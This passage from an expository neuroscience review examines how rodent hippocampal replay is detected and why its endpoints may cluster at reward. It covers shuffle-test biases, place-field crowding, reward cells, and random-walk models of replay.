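The tests can even add to the imbalance, because replay of a path with more recorded cells reaches significance more easily. Van der Meer and colleagues compare a map with five recorded cells and a map with three. Five cells can fire in 120 orders, so the correct order has a 1 in 120 probability of occurring by chance. Three cells can fire in only six orders, so even a perfect sequence has a 1 in 6 probability of occurring by chance and cannot reach the usual threshold of 5 per cent.

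Unevenness in the place fields or decoded locations can also affect some shuffle tests. Shifting fields at random spreads them over the track, so an event can score higher than its shuffled versions partly because the real fields are bunched. Another method shifts the decoded location in each slice by a random amount, as if every location were equally likely, so an event can score higher partly because decoded locations gather near reward. Swapping slices between events avoids this problem because it keeps the overall distribution of decoded locations. But it treats any slice as equally likely to follow any other, and cells that fire in long bursts violate that assumption.

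### How often detection goes wrong

Experimenters cannot check the replays they detect against the truth, because no independent record exists of what a rat's brain has replayed. Takigawa and colleagues found a partial substitute in recordings from five rats that ran on two new tracks. They used the order of firing to classify events as replays of one track or the other. They then decoded the same events while ignoring order, using only cells with fields on both tracks, and measured which track received more probability. If the detected sequences are real, the two classifications should tend to agree. As a baseline, they randomly swapped each cell's two fields between the tracks, as *Experience-driven rate modulation is reinstated during hippocampal replay* (2022) also describes.

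To estimate false positives, Takigawa and colleagues scrambled the cell identities in real bursts and ran the detection methods on these scrambled events. With a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, between 2 and 18 per cent of them passed, depending on the method. A method that correlates the order of spikes with the order of place fields had an error rate of about 17 per cent when it counted every spike, but little more than 5 per cent when it counted one spike per cell. Place cells often fire several spikes in quick succession, and these are not independent evidence. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that every method had an error rate of 5 per cent, the detected events agreed with the cross-check about equally well, but the methods still differed in how many events they found.

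This cross-check is too coarse to test where a replay ends. It can show that a replay belongs to track 1, but a replay of track 1 that the analysis cuts off halfway would also pass. Takigawa and colleagues suggest that the approach might be adapted to compare parts of a single track, though they did not try it. In their data, replays on the track agreed with the cross-check better than chance even when ripple power was low. Detecting replay in waking animals therefore does not require a ripple threshold, though they recommend one for rest after the task.

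In *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay*, Trimper, Trettel and colleagues (2017) paired replays from place cells in some rats with firing from grid cells in others. (Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many regularly spaced locations.) Cells in different rats could not have been replaying anything together, yet some of the published methods detected coordinated replay in a significant proportion of cases. Stricter tests and a minimum number of spikes removed most of these false positives. However, raising the minimum can also widen the gap between densely and sparsely covered places, as the table shows, which makes fair counting harder.

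### Fairer comparisons

The most direct remedy is to equalise the data. If a rat has made 50 runs to one place and 10 to another, van der Meer and colleagues recommend estimating the fields from 10 runs to each, though decoding accuracy drops substantially with fewer than five runs. Experimenters can also match cell numbers by discarding cells at random until each place has the same number, then repeating the analysis with many random choices. In the worked example, both wells would then have 15 cells and a detection rate of 16 per cent. The comparison would be fair, but the analysis would miss about five in six replays to each well. Even with equal numbers, the two groups of cells may differ in firing rate or in how sharply their fields are defined.

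Matching leaves some cells out of the analysis so that each place is represented by the same number of cells. If the excess of replay endpoints at reward then disappears, the decoder probably created it. If the excess remains, replays probably do end there more often, but possibly because the brain has more cells for that place. Matched data cannot distinguish this explanation from a goal signal, because the cells left out of the analysis were still in the brain during replay.

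Another approach is to give each location its own baseline instead of an equal share. Van der Meer and colleagues suggest decoding stretches of running that were not used to measure the fields, where the rat's true position is known. Suppose an experimenter takes equal amounts of such data from all 36 wells and the decoder assigns 5 per cent of it to HOME. The baseline for HOME should then be 5 per cent rather than the equal share of just under 3 per cent. But this baseline applies to replay only if cells fire in much the same way during replay as during running.

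Replay as a whole can also serve as the baseline. *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience* (2015) compares the replay content that preceded spikes in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region involved in reward, with the content of all replay, decoded in the same way. Any preference of the decoder for reward sites affects both and largely cancels out. However, this comparison can show only a difference between kinds of replay, not whether replay as a whole favours reward.

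To test whether decoding favors the goal, experimenters can simulate spikes for replays that end equally often at every well, run the full analysis, and count how many endpoints it places at the goal. The result depends on how well the model that generates the spikes matches real activity. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* (2026) reduces this dependence by inserting known patterns into real recordings of human brain activity, made before the participants had seen any of the stimuli. The background noise is real, but the inserted events follow the detection method's assumptions, so the test gives an upper limit on the method's sensitivity. A similar test in rats would insert artificial replays with known endpoints into activity recorded while the animals pause.

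TDLM, the method tested there, estimates how strongly activity for one place or picture predicts activity for another a fixed time later. It averages over many events, so it gives no endpoint for a single replay. *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* (Liu, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, warns that unequal experience of two tracks can bias a comparison of their replay whichever method is used. It recommends varying the design across subjects so that biases do not all point the same way, comparing conditions within each subject, and judging the effect against the variation between subjects.

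Liu and colleagues concede that this may be impractical in rodent studies, which use few animals. The open-field experiment had four rats. If each rat were equally likely to show an excess or a deficit at HOME, even an excess in all four would have a 1 in 16 chance of arising by luck. Varying the rewarded well between rats would cancel a bias towards one corner of the room, but not a bias due to place fields that gather around reward, because that bias would follow the reward in every rat.

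Comparing the same well under different cues is safer than comparing different wells. In the hypothetical experiment, a tone means that food will be at A and a buzzer means that it will be at B. Suppose that half of all replays truly end at A after the tone and a quarter after the buzzer, and that the analysis detects 74 per cent of replays that end at A and 16 per cent of the rest. Of the detected replays, about 82 per cent will end at A after the tone and about 60 per cent after the buzzer. Both shares are far too high, but the odds of ending at A are still three times as high after the tone as after the buzzer, both in the data (about 4.5 against 1.5) and in truth (1 against one third). The detection bias multiplies both odds by the same amount, so it cannot create an effect of the cue.

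This holds only if detection is equally good after both sounds. Van der Meer and colleagues warn that cells can become more or less excitable over time, which changes how many fire in a burst and therefore which bursts pass the minimum for detection. Experimenters can check for this by comparing events with similar spiking. Widloski and Foster compared replays that had ripples or bursts with replays that didn't, and the difference in decoding quality disappeared when they matched the two groups on spikes per second and active cells per second.

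## Place fields that crowd around reward

Even a perfect decoder would find extra endpoints at a well if the brain had more cells for that well than for others. A replay advances when active place cells excite cells with neighbouring fields. If a location had twice as many cells, activity might spread to them more easily and last longer, which could make more replays stall and end there.

The biased-map explanation works only if place fields crowd around reward in the tasks where replays end there, and if the crowding carries over from running to ripples. The evidence on both points is mixed.

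### Fields that gather at a learned site

In an experiment by Hollup and colleagues (2001), which Moser and Paulsen describe in a review, rats swam around a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform that always stood in the same place. On test trials, when the platform was unavailable, more than twice as many cells fired most strongly around its usual position as in equally large areas elsewhere. Rats trained with a platform that kept moving showed no such crowding. The reward was escape from the water, so crowding does not require food.

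In *The reorganization and reactivation of hippocampal maps predict spatial memory performance* (2010), Dupret, O'Neill and colleagues followed the change within a single day. Their rats searched a board of wells for food hidden in three of them. The food stayed in the same wells for about 40 trials and moved to three others the next day. Before and after each day's learning, the rats explored the board without food, and the researchers counted the place cells whose fields were centred on that day's three wells.

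In CA1, the part of the hippocampus where most replay is recorded, the share of such cells rose from 9.0 to 20.3 per cent. In CA3, which sends input to CA1, it hardly changed (9.9 to 11.2 per cent). These figures leave out spikes fired during ripples, so replay did not create the extra fields. The comparison uses the same wells before and after they became goals, which rules out permanent features of the board as the cause. The board held no food during either count, so the cells were not responding to food.

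The rats had also spent more time at the baited wells and had taken regular routes between them. To test whether this behavior was enough to attract place fields, Dupret and colleagues ran a second version in which objects marked the baited wells. The rats ate as much, spent about as long at the wells and took similarly regular paths, but they did not need to remember where the food was, and later tests showed that they had not learned the locations. The share of fields at the wells did not rise. The share at the start box did not rise significantly either, although the rats received food there on every trial. Nothing about the start box changed from day to day.

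So reward, time and repetition were not enough to make fields gather in this task. Fields gathered where the rat had to learn a new location. Dupret and colleagues concede that fields might instead gather wherever the rat attends to its position, and that a rat looking for hidden food attends to different things than one heading for an object. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* (2026) reports goal-related changes in single cells on a similar board, where five rats learned two new food sites each day.

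### Cells that follow the reward when it moves

A surplus of place fields at a reward site could belong to ordinary place cells that have acquired fields there, or to cells that respond to something about reward and would stop firing there if the reward were moved. The two look identical while the reward stays in place.

Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, distinguished between them by moving the reward. Mice ran along a virtual corridor while a microscope recorded thousands of cells in CA1 and the neighbouring subiculum, using calcium signals that rise when a cell fires. The mice received water 366 centimetres along the track, and place fields covered the track evenly except for a surplus near that point. In later sessions, the water location alternated between 366 and 166 centimetres in blocks of trials.

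Most cells with fields in both conditions either kept them in place or shifted them to apparently random positions. A separate group, 4.2 per cent of the cells with fields in both conditions and 0.8 per cent of all the cells recorded, fired near the water wherever it was. Cells that fired near the first reward site tended either to keep firing there or to switch to the second site, with few firing in between.

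Other mice switched between two corridors with different walls. Place cells that fired in both corridors changed their positions more or less at random, but cells that fired near reward in one tended to fire near reward in the other. Gauthier and Tank fitted a statistical model to these shifts and estimated that such cells accounted for the entire surplus near reward (100 per cent, with a confidence interval from 99.6 to 100). In this task, the map of places was even, and a small population of reward cells added the surplus.

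Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025) found in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* that reward affects firing over a much larger part of the track. Eleven mice learned to lick for sugar water in an unmarked 50-centimetre zone of a 450-centimetre virtual track, and the researchers moved the zone every few days. On average, 21 per cent of place cells kept their fields in place when the zone moved within the same environment. Other cells' fields moved with the zone and stayed about the same distance from the reward. A cell that had fired a metre before the old zone would fire about a metre before the new one. These reward-relative cells rose from 13.7 per cent of place cells at the first move to 19.4 per cent at the last.

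Only some of these cells fired close to reward. As a group, they tracked the mouse's position relative to reward from about a metre before the start of the reward zone to a metre and a half after it. This resembles one of the two mechanisms Pfeiffer proposed for replay, in which a second map gives the distance from any location to an important place. Such a map could guide a sequence to reward from far away, whereas a cluster of fields at the reward site could do so only if activity happened to come near it.

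Gauthier and Tank describe reward cells as a dedicated population that keeps its role in every environment, whereas Sosa and colleagues describe a role that cells can take up and drop. In cells with two fields, the fields largely moved independently, so one could follow the reward while the other stayed put. If Sosa and colleagues are right, experimenters cannot label a cell as a reward cell once and rely on that in later sessions.

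### Reward firing moves earlier over weeks

In *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus* (2026), Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues recorded CA1 in seven mice over several weeks. A white square appeared on the left or right of a touchscreen. After a delay, the mouse had to touch the opposite side and then run to a port at the back of the box for its reward. On average, 8.5 per cent of cells fired during reward, but that percentage fell over the sessions, while the proportions that fired at the touchscreen or on the way to the port rose.

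Part of the decline came from cells that changed their timing. The researchers tracked 225 reward cells across sessions, and 47 of them (21 per cent) fired progressively earlier, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Of these, 28 shifted enough to count as screen or approach cells in later sessions. Shifts toward later firing were no more common than expected by chance. Many cells also fired less over time.

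Yaghoubi and colleagues reproduced the shift with temporal-difference learning, a method in which a system learns to predict reward from the difference between successive predictions. At each step it calculates an error,

δ = r + γ v(next) − v(now)

where r is the reward just received, v is the predicted future reward at a given point, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes distant rewards count for less. At first the error is large only at the reward. Once v has risen just before the reward, the reward is no longer a surprise, and the error appears at earlier points. In the simulation, 1,000 model place cells covered the run from screen to port, and firing related to reward moved backwards as it had in the mice.

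Sosa and colleagues saw the number of reward-relative cells grow over two weeks, but they counted cells at any distance from a reward that kept moving, whereas Yaghoubi and colleagues counted cells active while the mouse consumed a reward that always came from the same port. Both results are compatible with a growing number of cells representing the approach to the reward. If that number does grow and crowding determines where replays end, replays in a highly trained animal should start to end short of the reward. If the goal determines where they end, they should continue to end at the reward.

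### Tasks in which fields stay evenly spread

The open-field task is one of several in which researchers looked for crowding and did not find it. For *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*, Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2019) trained six rats in a round arena with two unmarked goal zones. A rat had to enter either zone and wait two seconds. A pellet then dropped from above and rolled to an unpredictable spot, so the goal and the food were in different places.

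In some sessions, each zone released one pellet. In others, one zone released one and the other released none or three. The rats soon favoured the zone that released more. Their place cells kept the same fields and did not consistently fire more or less when a zone's value changed. The rats evidently knew what each zone was worth, so this knowledge must have been stored outside the place fields.

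The evidence against crowding is weaker than the evidence on value. Duvelle and colleagues compared the goal zones with two control zones of equal size. Of the 34 field centres in these four zones, 22 were in the goal zones. That 1.8 to 1 ratio is close to the doubling in the ring-shaped pool. It was not statistically significant, but with 34 fields the true ratio could plausibly be anything from about even to more than three to one.

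Two further comparisons found no significant effect. When the researchers assigned all 134 fields to the nearest goal or control zone, 56 per cent were nearer a goal, though a small cluster at the goals would hardly change that figure. Firing rates inside fields were also similar in the goal and control zones. Nearly half of the fields belonged to CA3 cells, and Dupret and colleagues had found no crowding in CA3 either. The CA1 fields alone showed no significant surplus, but there were even fewer of them to count. The recordings are compatible with either an even map or moderate crowding in CA1.

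LaChance, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*, used a similar task in which rats triggered the release of scattered food by entering an unmarked zone. They recorded from the postrhinal cortex and the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's spatial input. Neither grid cells nor other spatial cells favoured the goal. This suggests that where crowding does occur, the hippocampus may not simply inherit it from these areas, although the evidence would be stronger if it came from a task with crowding.

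### Do repeated paths explain the difference?

LaChance and colleagues point out that studies that found crowding generally had animals repeat the same paths to the goal, while studies that found none had animals reach it from many directions. This pattern fits Pfeiffer's argument about the open field, since repeating a path activates the same cells each time and gives their connections more chances to change.

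The pattern is real, but the studies differ in other ways too.

| Task | Same paths repeated | Reward received at the goal | Animal must remember the site | Crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollup and colleagues, fixed platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dupret and colleagues, hidden food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in CA1 |
| Dupret and colleagues, marked food | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gauthier and Tank, moving reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from reward cells |
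| Pfeiffer, open field | Rarely | Yes | Yes | None detected |
| Duvelle and colleagues, two zones | Rarely | No | Yes | None detected |

The marked-food version shows that repeated paths are not enough to produce crowding. They may still be necessary, but the evidence depends heavily on the open field. The rats in Duvelle's task ate somewhere other than the goal, which could explain the absence of crowding equally well. LaChance and colleagues suggest that anticipation of reward at the site may explain the stronger entorhinal firing that an earlier study found near a goal.

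Varied paths are not the only possible explanation for the lack of crowding in the open field. Pfeiffer notes that in two earlier studies where fields gathered at goals that changed daily, the rats began each day by checking the previous day's sites. The open-field rats did not visit the previous day's HOME more often than chance. Pfeiffer suggests that they may have learned not to during weeks of training in which no well served as HOME twice. Perhaps their maps changed less because they treated each day's goal as temporary. Pfeiffer also suggests that crowding might have appeared with more experience. Limited experience seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because crowding developed within 40 trials on the food board and an open-field session could run to 30 trials.

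Repetition is an especially poor explanation for reward cells. When Gauthier and Tank moved the water in their corridor, the cells' activity shifted after the mouse had found it at the new site once or twice. Gradual change from repeated runs could not move a field two metres that fast. Repetition might draw ordinary place fields toward reward, while reward cells depend on the animal's knowledge of where reward is.

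Experimenters could test the effect of repetition more directly by hiding food on the board and starting all trials from one box on some days, but varying the starting place on others. The food, the wells and the need to remember would stay the same.

### Does crowding carry over into replay?

After each learning session, Dupret and colleagues let their rats rest in the start box and recorded ripples. They first found that pairs of cells with overlapping fields tended to fire together in ripples, and that this tendency was stronger for cells with fields near the new food wells than for cells with fields near the start box. Having more cells near the wells cannot alone explain this result, because they measured how closely each pair's firing in ripples matched the overlap of its fields.

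They then compared the firing in each ripple with the firing typical of each location on the board. Most ripples matched one of the food wells best. The more often ripples matched a particular well, the more often the rat later crossed it in the test without food (r = 0.62). The correlation fell only to 0.50 when they controlled for the share of place cells at the wells, so crowding alone did not explain it. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point out that this work did not show that the reactivation caused the better memory.

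In the drug experiment, Dupret and colleagues gave some rats CPP, which blocks a receptor needed for many lasting changes in the connections between neurons. These rats learned the day's wells at the usual speed, and their fields gathered there during learning. But the rest that followed lacked the extra reactivation of the wells, and two hours after learning both the crowding and the memory were gone. Crowding during a task therefore does not guarantee extra reactivation afterwards. Stronger connections between the cells may matter more than the number of cells, although the crowded map may also have begun to revert by the time the rats rested.

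These results show reactivation, which is a weaker finding than replay with an endpoint. Dupret and colleagues treated the activity in the 100 milliseconds around each ripple's peak as one pattern and assigned it one location, so a ripple that matched a food well might have started there, passed through it or ended there. The rats were also resting after the task rather than pausing during it. A dense cluster of place fields at a well may make a match with that well easier to detect, for reasons that also apply to decoding.

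In another experiment, changes in the map did carry over to events that qualified as replay. Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), in *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, trained rats to reach food in a maze while avoiding arms where something unpleasant happened. Some place cells changed their fields during learning, and these took part in ripples and replay more than the stable cells did, although both groups fired at similar rates while the rats moved through the maze. If the same holds for cells whose fields shift towards reward, those cells would take part in replay more than others, and a modest surplus of fields near reward in the map could become a larger one in replay.

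Over several days, however, reactivation may work against crowding by helping to preserve place fields far from reward. In *Reactivation predicts the consolidation of unbiased long-term cognitive maps*, Grosmark and colleagues (2021) followed place cells in mice for two weeks of reward learning and rest. Fields near reward were generally more stable from day to day than fields elsewhere. But the link between a cell's reactivation during rest and the later stability of its field was strongest for fields far from reward.

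This is consistent with the results from the food board. Ripples can represent the food wells more often than other places and still matter most for fields elsewhere, because fields near reward may be stable enough without them. But the finding counts against a simple feedback loop in which crowding draws replay to reward, replay strengthens the fields there, and the map becomes more biased toward reward every day.

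In the open field, the surplus of place-field peaks at HOME was only about a third, even at face value. If replay endpoints were proportional to the number of fields, their excess at HOME would be no larger. Crowding could have produced a larger excess only if something amplified its effect, such as stronger connections or the preference for recently changed cells that Ormond and colleagues found.

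### Goal code, reward code or map feature

A cell that always fires at the reward site may be an ordinary place cell whose field moved there because of past reward, which would make it a feature of the map. It may instead represent reward or the expectation of reward, or it may represent the place the animal is now trying to reach.

These possibilities predict different firing when an animal passes a reward it is not seeking. Suppose a rat crosses well A on its way to well B and knows that both contain food. A place cell with a field at A should fire as it does on any other crossing, and keep doing so for some time after A stops providing food. A cell that represents expected reward should also fire at A, but should stop as soon as the rat learns that A is empty. A cell that represents the current goal should stay silent at A and fire at B.

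The reward cells in the virtual corridor do not behave like slowly changing features of the map, because their firing fields moved within a trial or two. Many of them also fired before the water arrived, some before the mouse began to slow down, so they were not responding to the water itself. It is harder to tell whether they represent expected reward or the current goal. Mice sometimes slowed and licked at the site that was not delivering water in the current block, as if they expected water there. In one example session, reward cells that normally fired before the water were less than half as active before these stops at the wrong site as before the correct site, and across all the mice the difference was larger.

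If the cells represented wherever the mouse was trying to get water, they should have fired fully at the wrong site too. The same is true if they represented a firm expectation of water, unless the mouse was only checking. Gauthier and Tank conclude that the cells reflect some internal state that differed between the two sites. That state could be the mouse's confidence, or a memory of the current block that did not fully control its behaviour.

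Duvelle and colleagues found a different signal that comes closer to the case of a goal the animal is not seeking. Place fields did not gather at the goal zones, but cells with fields elsewhere fired more in those zones while the rat moved slowly, as it did when waiting for a pellet. At the left goal, for example, their median rate was 0.33 spikes a second, compared with 0.10 in the control zone. The difference disappeared when the rat ran through the zones without stopping, whereas a feature of the map should have persisted. The firing also did not depend on how much the zone paid, which counts against a reward code. It could represent the goal, the act of waiting, or the time elapsed during the two-second wait.

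All three kinds of cell can be indistinguishable in replay decoding. If reward stays at one site throughout a session, a cell that follows reward has a field there like any place cell, and the decoder counts its spikes as evidence for that site. In a recording of 200 place cells, 4 per cent would be eight cells. If those eight fired in ripples whenever the rat expected food, some replays would appear to reach the reward even if the sequence of place cells ended short of it. Experimenters could check this by moving the reward at the end of the session to identify the cells that follow it, and then decoding the earlier replays without those cells.

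## Replay as sampling along learned paths

Even if the same number of cells represented every place, replays could still follow well-worn paths to reward. How often they did so would depend on where the rat has run and how quickly the links between places change.

### A walk through learned transitions

When a rat pauses, its surroundings probably activate the cells for its present location, and activity spreads from there along the links. But links alone would not produce a single path. Pfeiffer points out that on an open floor with equally strong links in every direction, activity would spread outwards in a ring. Something, probably inhibition between cells, must confine it to one place at a time. In Pfeiffer's model, the activity repeatedly stays at one place while firing is strong, then moves as firing weakens to a neighbouring place, most likely the one with the strongest link.

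The simplest mathematical version treats replay as a random walk. The transition matrix, T, is a table with one row and one column for each place. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the next place is j when the present place is i, so each row adds up to one. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and Tⁿ gives them for n steps. If a replay starts at s and takes n steps, the chance that it ends at e is

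P(e | s, M) = the entry of Tⁿ in row s and column e.

This is the purest form of biased sampling, because the expression includes T, which is part of the map, M, but not the current goal, G. Reward history, H, matters only because past rewards influenced where the rat ran while T was forming.

### Five places in a row

Suppose five places, A to E, lie in a row, with reward at E. The rat has mostly run towards E, so each step of a replay goes right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. A step into the wall at either end leaves the position unchanged.

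A three-step replay from C can finish at E only by stepping right three times. The first two steps take it to E, and the third goes into the wall, so it stays there. The probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If steps to the right and left were equally likely, it would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent.

| Endpoint after three steps from C | Right 0.8, left 0.2 | Even steps |
|---|---|---|
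| A | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| B | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| C | 0% | 0% |
| D | 38.4% | 37.5% |
| E | 51.2% | 12.5% |

An experimenter who compared these endpoints with an even spread would find a strong bias towards ending at E. But if the food moves to A and the rat learns this while T stays the same, 51 per cent of these replays will still end at E and fewer than 1 per cent at A.

How long this lasts depends on how fast T changes. Suppose each time the rat leaves a place, the stored probability of stepping right moves a tenth of the way towards what the rat has just done. If the rat now goes left four times out of five, the stored preference for going right will disappear after about seven departures from each place, or about 70 if the probability moves only a hundredth of the way each time. A quickly learned map can therefore look much like a goal signal in any experiment that gives the rat a few practice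 runs to the new site.

### The successor representation

Real replays vary in length. The successor representation deals with this by adding up the transition probabilities for every number of steps:

(I − γT)⁻¹ = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents staying at the start, and γ is a number between zero and one that discounts later steps, making them count for less. The entry in row s and column e is the expected discounted number of visits to e on a walk from s.

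The same matrix gives the probability of each endpoint when replays vary in length. If a replay starts at s, and after each place continues with probability γ or otherwise stops, the chance that it stops at e is (1 − γ) times the matrix entry for s and e. When γ is 0.75, replays average three steps, and those starting from C end at E 37 per cent of the time with the biased walk and 11 per cent with the even walk.

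Habitual travel to reward distorts this matrix as well as T. A and E are both two steps from C, and with even steps both have an entry of 0.46. With the learned bias, the entry for E rises to 1.48 and the entry for A falls to 0.04, as if E had moved closer and A had moved away. Diekmann and colleagues (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, avoid this distortion by using a default representation. They calculate it as though the animal moved at random, so it reflects walls and distances but not habits. A sampler that used only the default representation would follow the layout of the maze without favoring the usual route to food.

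### Return trips can cancel the bias

The five-place example leaves out what the rat does after eating. Over a session, a rat leaves each place as often as it enters it, give or take one. On a track where it shuttles between A and E, it therefore passes through C about equally often in each direction. If T pools runs in both directions, a step from C is about equally likely to go left or right, however many times the rat has run to food.

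The same counting argument applies to pooled transitions in any maze. If replays start at each place in proportion to how often the rat has visited it, they will also end there in proportion to visits, however long the replays are. A frequently visited well will be the endpoint of many replays, but its share of endpoints will not exceed its share of visits. This baseline counts visits. Pfeiffer and Foster ruled out a different one in 2013, occupancy, which measured time.

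A drift as strong as 0.8 against 0.2 requires some asymmetry between the two directions. The experimenter may carry the rat back to the start after each run, so that it never makes the return trip. Learning may be stronger on the way to reward than on the way back. Or the map may represent the two directions separately, as it can on a track where many place cells fire only when the rat runs in one direction. A sequence that begins among the rightward cells will then tend to continue right until it reaches E. A sequence that begins among the leftward cells will likewise tend to run to A, so separate maps explain why replays reach the ends of a track better than they explain a preference for one end.

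### Replay after random foraging

If replay samples learned transitions, it should have no preferred destination when the rat has had none. In *Hippocampal reactivation of random trajectories resembling Brownian diffusion*, Stella, Baracskay and colleagues (2019) studied four rats that chased scattered pellets in a familiar round arena 1.2 metres across, then rested in a separate box. They decoded the ripples during rest, using windows of 15 spikes each, and measured how far the decoded location moved over different intervals.

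In a straight run at constant speed, distance doubles when time doubles. A random walk keeps turning back on itself, so it takes four times as long to get twice as far, which means that distance grows with time raised to the power of 0.5. The replays had exponents close to 0.5 at every speed the researchers examined. Neither the rats' own paths nor the paths decoded from firing while they ran followed this rule.

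The replays were therefore not copies of stretches of running. A sampler that chooses each step based on its current place, not the direction of its previous step, could produce this difference, because a running animal tends to keep going the way it is facing. The replays' starting points were spread almost evenly over the arena and had no detectable relation to where the rats had spent their time. From the middle of the arena, the first step had no preferred direction.

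Diekmann and colleagues reproduced the random walks in a simulated arena with no rewards, where every stored step was equally strong. The exponents in their simulations ranged from 0.467 to 0.574, compared with 0.45 to 0.53 in the rats. Their model, which has no variable for a goal, draws each step from experiences near the one it has just replayed and temporarily blocks those it has recently used.

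Stella and colleagues suggest that undirected spreading may be the default, and that salient or often repeated episodes may bias it. Their data provide a baseline but do not test that idea, because the rats had no fixed food site to find and were resting outside the arena. In ISTA's *Memories of movement are replayed randomly during sleep*, Stella asks how the randomness changes when the rat has an intention.

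Replay is often straighter in other settings. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* (2026) reports that on narrow tracks, a considerable proportion of ripple events drift steadily in one direction instead of wandering. But a straight path is poor evidence that replay is heading for a goal, because straightness can depend on the state of the network. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* (2026) describes a network model that switches between wandering and fast-spreading paths when a single property of its cells, adaptation, changes. Adaptation is the tendency of a cell that has been firing to become harder to excite, which pushes activity on to new places. In recordings from animals that performed a spatial memory task, replay also spread faster while they were awake than during the sleep that followed.

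### How practice changes the rate of replay

If replay follows well-worn paths, a path should appear in replay more often after more practice. In *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023) controlled the amount of practice. Each day, four rats ran 16 laps on one new track and between one and eight laps on another, with chocolate-flavoured milk at both ends. After two hours of rest, they ran on each track again for about 15 minutes, then rested once more.

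In the first 30 minutes of sleep after the first runs, the rats replayed the track with more laps about 1.9 times a minute and the other track 1.1 times. After the second runs, the order reversed, with 1.6 replays a minute of the more familiar track and 2.2 of the less familiar one. Practice on a new track increased its replay, but familiarity with a track reduced its replay after another equal period of running.

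The number of times the rats replayed a track while they were on it best predicted how often they replayed it during sleep. This number accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in sleep replay rates, compared with 35 per cent for time on the track and 39 per cent for the number of theta sequences. When both tracks were new, the rats produced awake replays at similar rates on each, but they spent longer on the track with more laps and so produced more replays there. On the second visit, the rate of awake replay was higher on the less familiar track.

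These results complicate the simple version of the worn-path account, in which each extra run makes a path more likely to be replayed. Each row of T holds proportions, so one lap and 16 identical laps would give the same matrix. The rate of replay must therefore depend on something T does not contain, such as the overall strength of the links or how novel the track still is.

Huelin Gorriz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of time spent on the track, or from that of reward, because the rats drank on every lap. They measured how often each track appeared in replay, not where on the track the replays ended. Their data support an effect of experience on which part of the map is replayed, but do not show whether experience makes replays end at reward sites.

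### Shortcuts that rats had never taken

Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues (2010), in *Hippocampal replay is not a simple function of experience*, reported the shortcuts between the arms of a maze that Pfeiffer's review describes. The maze was T-shaped, with loops leading back to the central arm. The rats had to turn left, turn right or alternate between the two, according to the review *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay*.

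In examples from IGERT's *Hippocampal Replay Isn't Just Rehearsal*, the shortcuts start at a feeding station. Gupta and colleagues also found that neither forward nor backward replays favoured the paths the rats had run most in the session. Together, the replays covered all the physically available routes.

A replay can take a shortcut without having a target. It can run backwards along one familiar arm to the junction and then forwards along the other. This requires links that work in both directions, and Pfeiffer cites experiments on slices of CA3 in which connections between cells strengthened regardless of which cell fired first. A sampler that followed such links would sometimes cross the junction by chance. The model by Diekmann and colleagues produces such shortcuts without a goal variable. The shortcuts are therefore evidence for a flexible map, and they would be evidence for a current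 goal only if their destinations changed with the goal.

The rats also replayed the side arm they had not just visited, even in sessions when they ran only to the other one. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) reproduces this result with a model in which the present context reactivates associated memories. The model had first learned both side arms, and because both connect to the central arm, activity could pass from the memory of one to the memory of the other.

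The lack of preference for practised paths is harder to reconcile with worn-path sampling. Huelin Gorriz and colleagues did find that extra laps increased replay, but their rats were new to the tracks, whereas the rats on the T-shaped maze had already explored both arms in training. Perhaps the first few runs strengthen a path enough for replay to follow it, and further runs add little. The rats' state also differed between the studies, as the lap effect was clear in sleep, while Gupta and colleagues recorded replay during pauses in the task. Either way, a worn path to food is a weaker explanation for replay's endpoints in a familiar maze than in a new one.

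### An arm the rats had seen but never entered

A shortcut still joins paths that the rat has already run. Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, looked for sequences through places where the rats had never been. Four rats ran up and down the stem of a T-shaped track. They could see the two arms through a barrier but not enter them. The experimenter then put rice at the end of one arm and stood beside it to attract each rat's attention. After at least ten minutes of this, the rat rested for an hour or more before the experimenter removed the barrier and let it run on both arms.

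The researchers could not measure place fields on the arms until those last runs, so they used the later fields to interpret the earlier rest. They looked for preplay, sequences that match a path the animal has yet to take. Among the bursts during rest that included enough cells with fields on the cued arm, 7.37 per cent matched the order of those fields, against 4.86 per cent expected by chance. For the uncued arm the figure was 4.41 per cent, close to chance. In the rest period before the rats had seen the track, the figure for the cued arm was only 4.74 per cent.

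The effect is small, with 120 matching events where chance would produce about 79. In the correspondence published with the paper by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues, the peer reviewers objected to its size and to the number of animals. One rat had contributed only nine matching events for the cued arm. Two rats showed significant preplay of one arm before they had seen the track, which raised the possibility of false positives. The reviewers also thought the original title, which used the phrase "desired paths", claimed too much, and asked why the results differed from earlier reports of preplay in animals that had never seen the track.

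The researchers changed the paper's title and reanalysed the three rats with the most cells by decoding all the spikes in each burst. More bursts still matched the cued arm (7.64 per cent) than the uncued arm (4.78 per cent). In the new analysis, no rat showed significant preplay of either arm before the cue. This makes a fault in the original matching method less likely, but both analyses used the same few animals.

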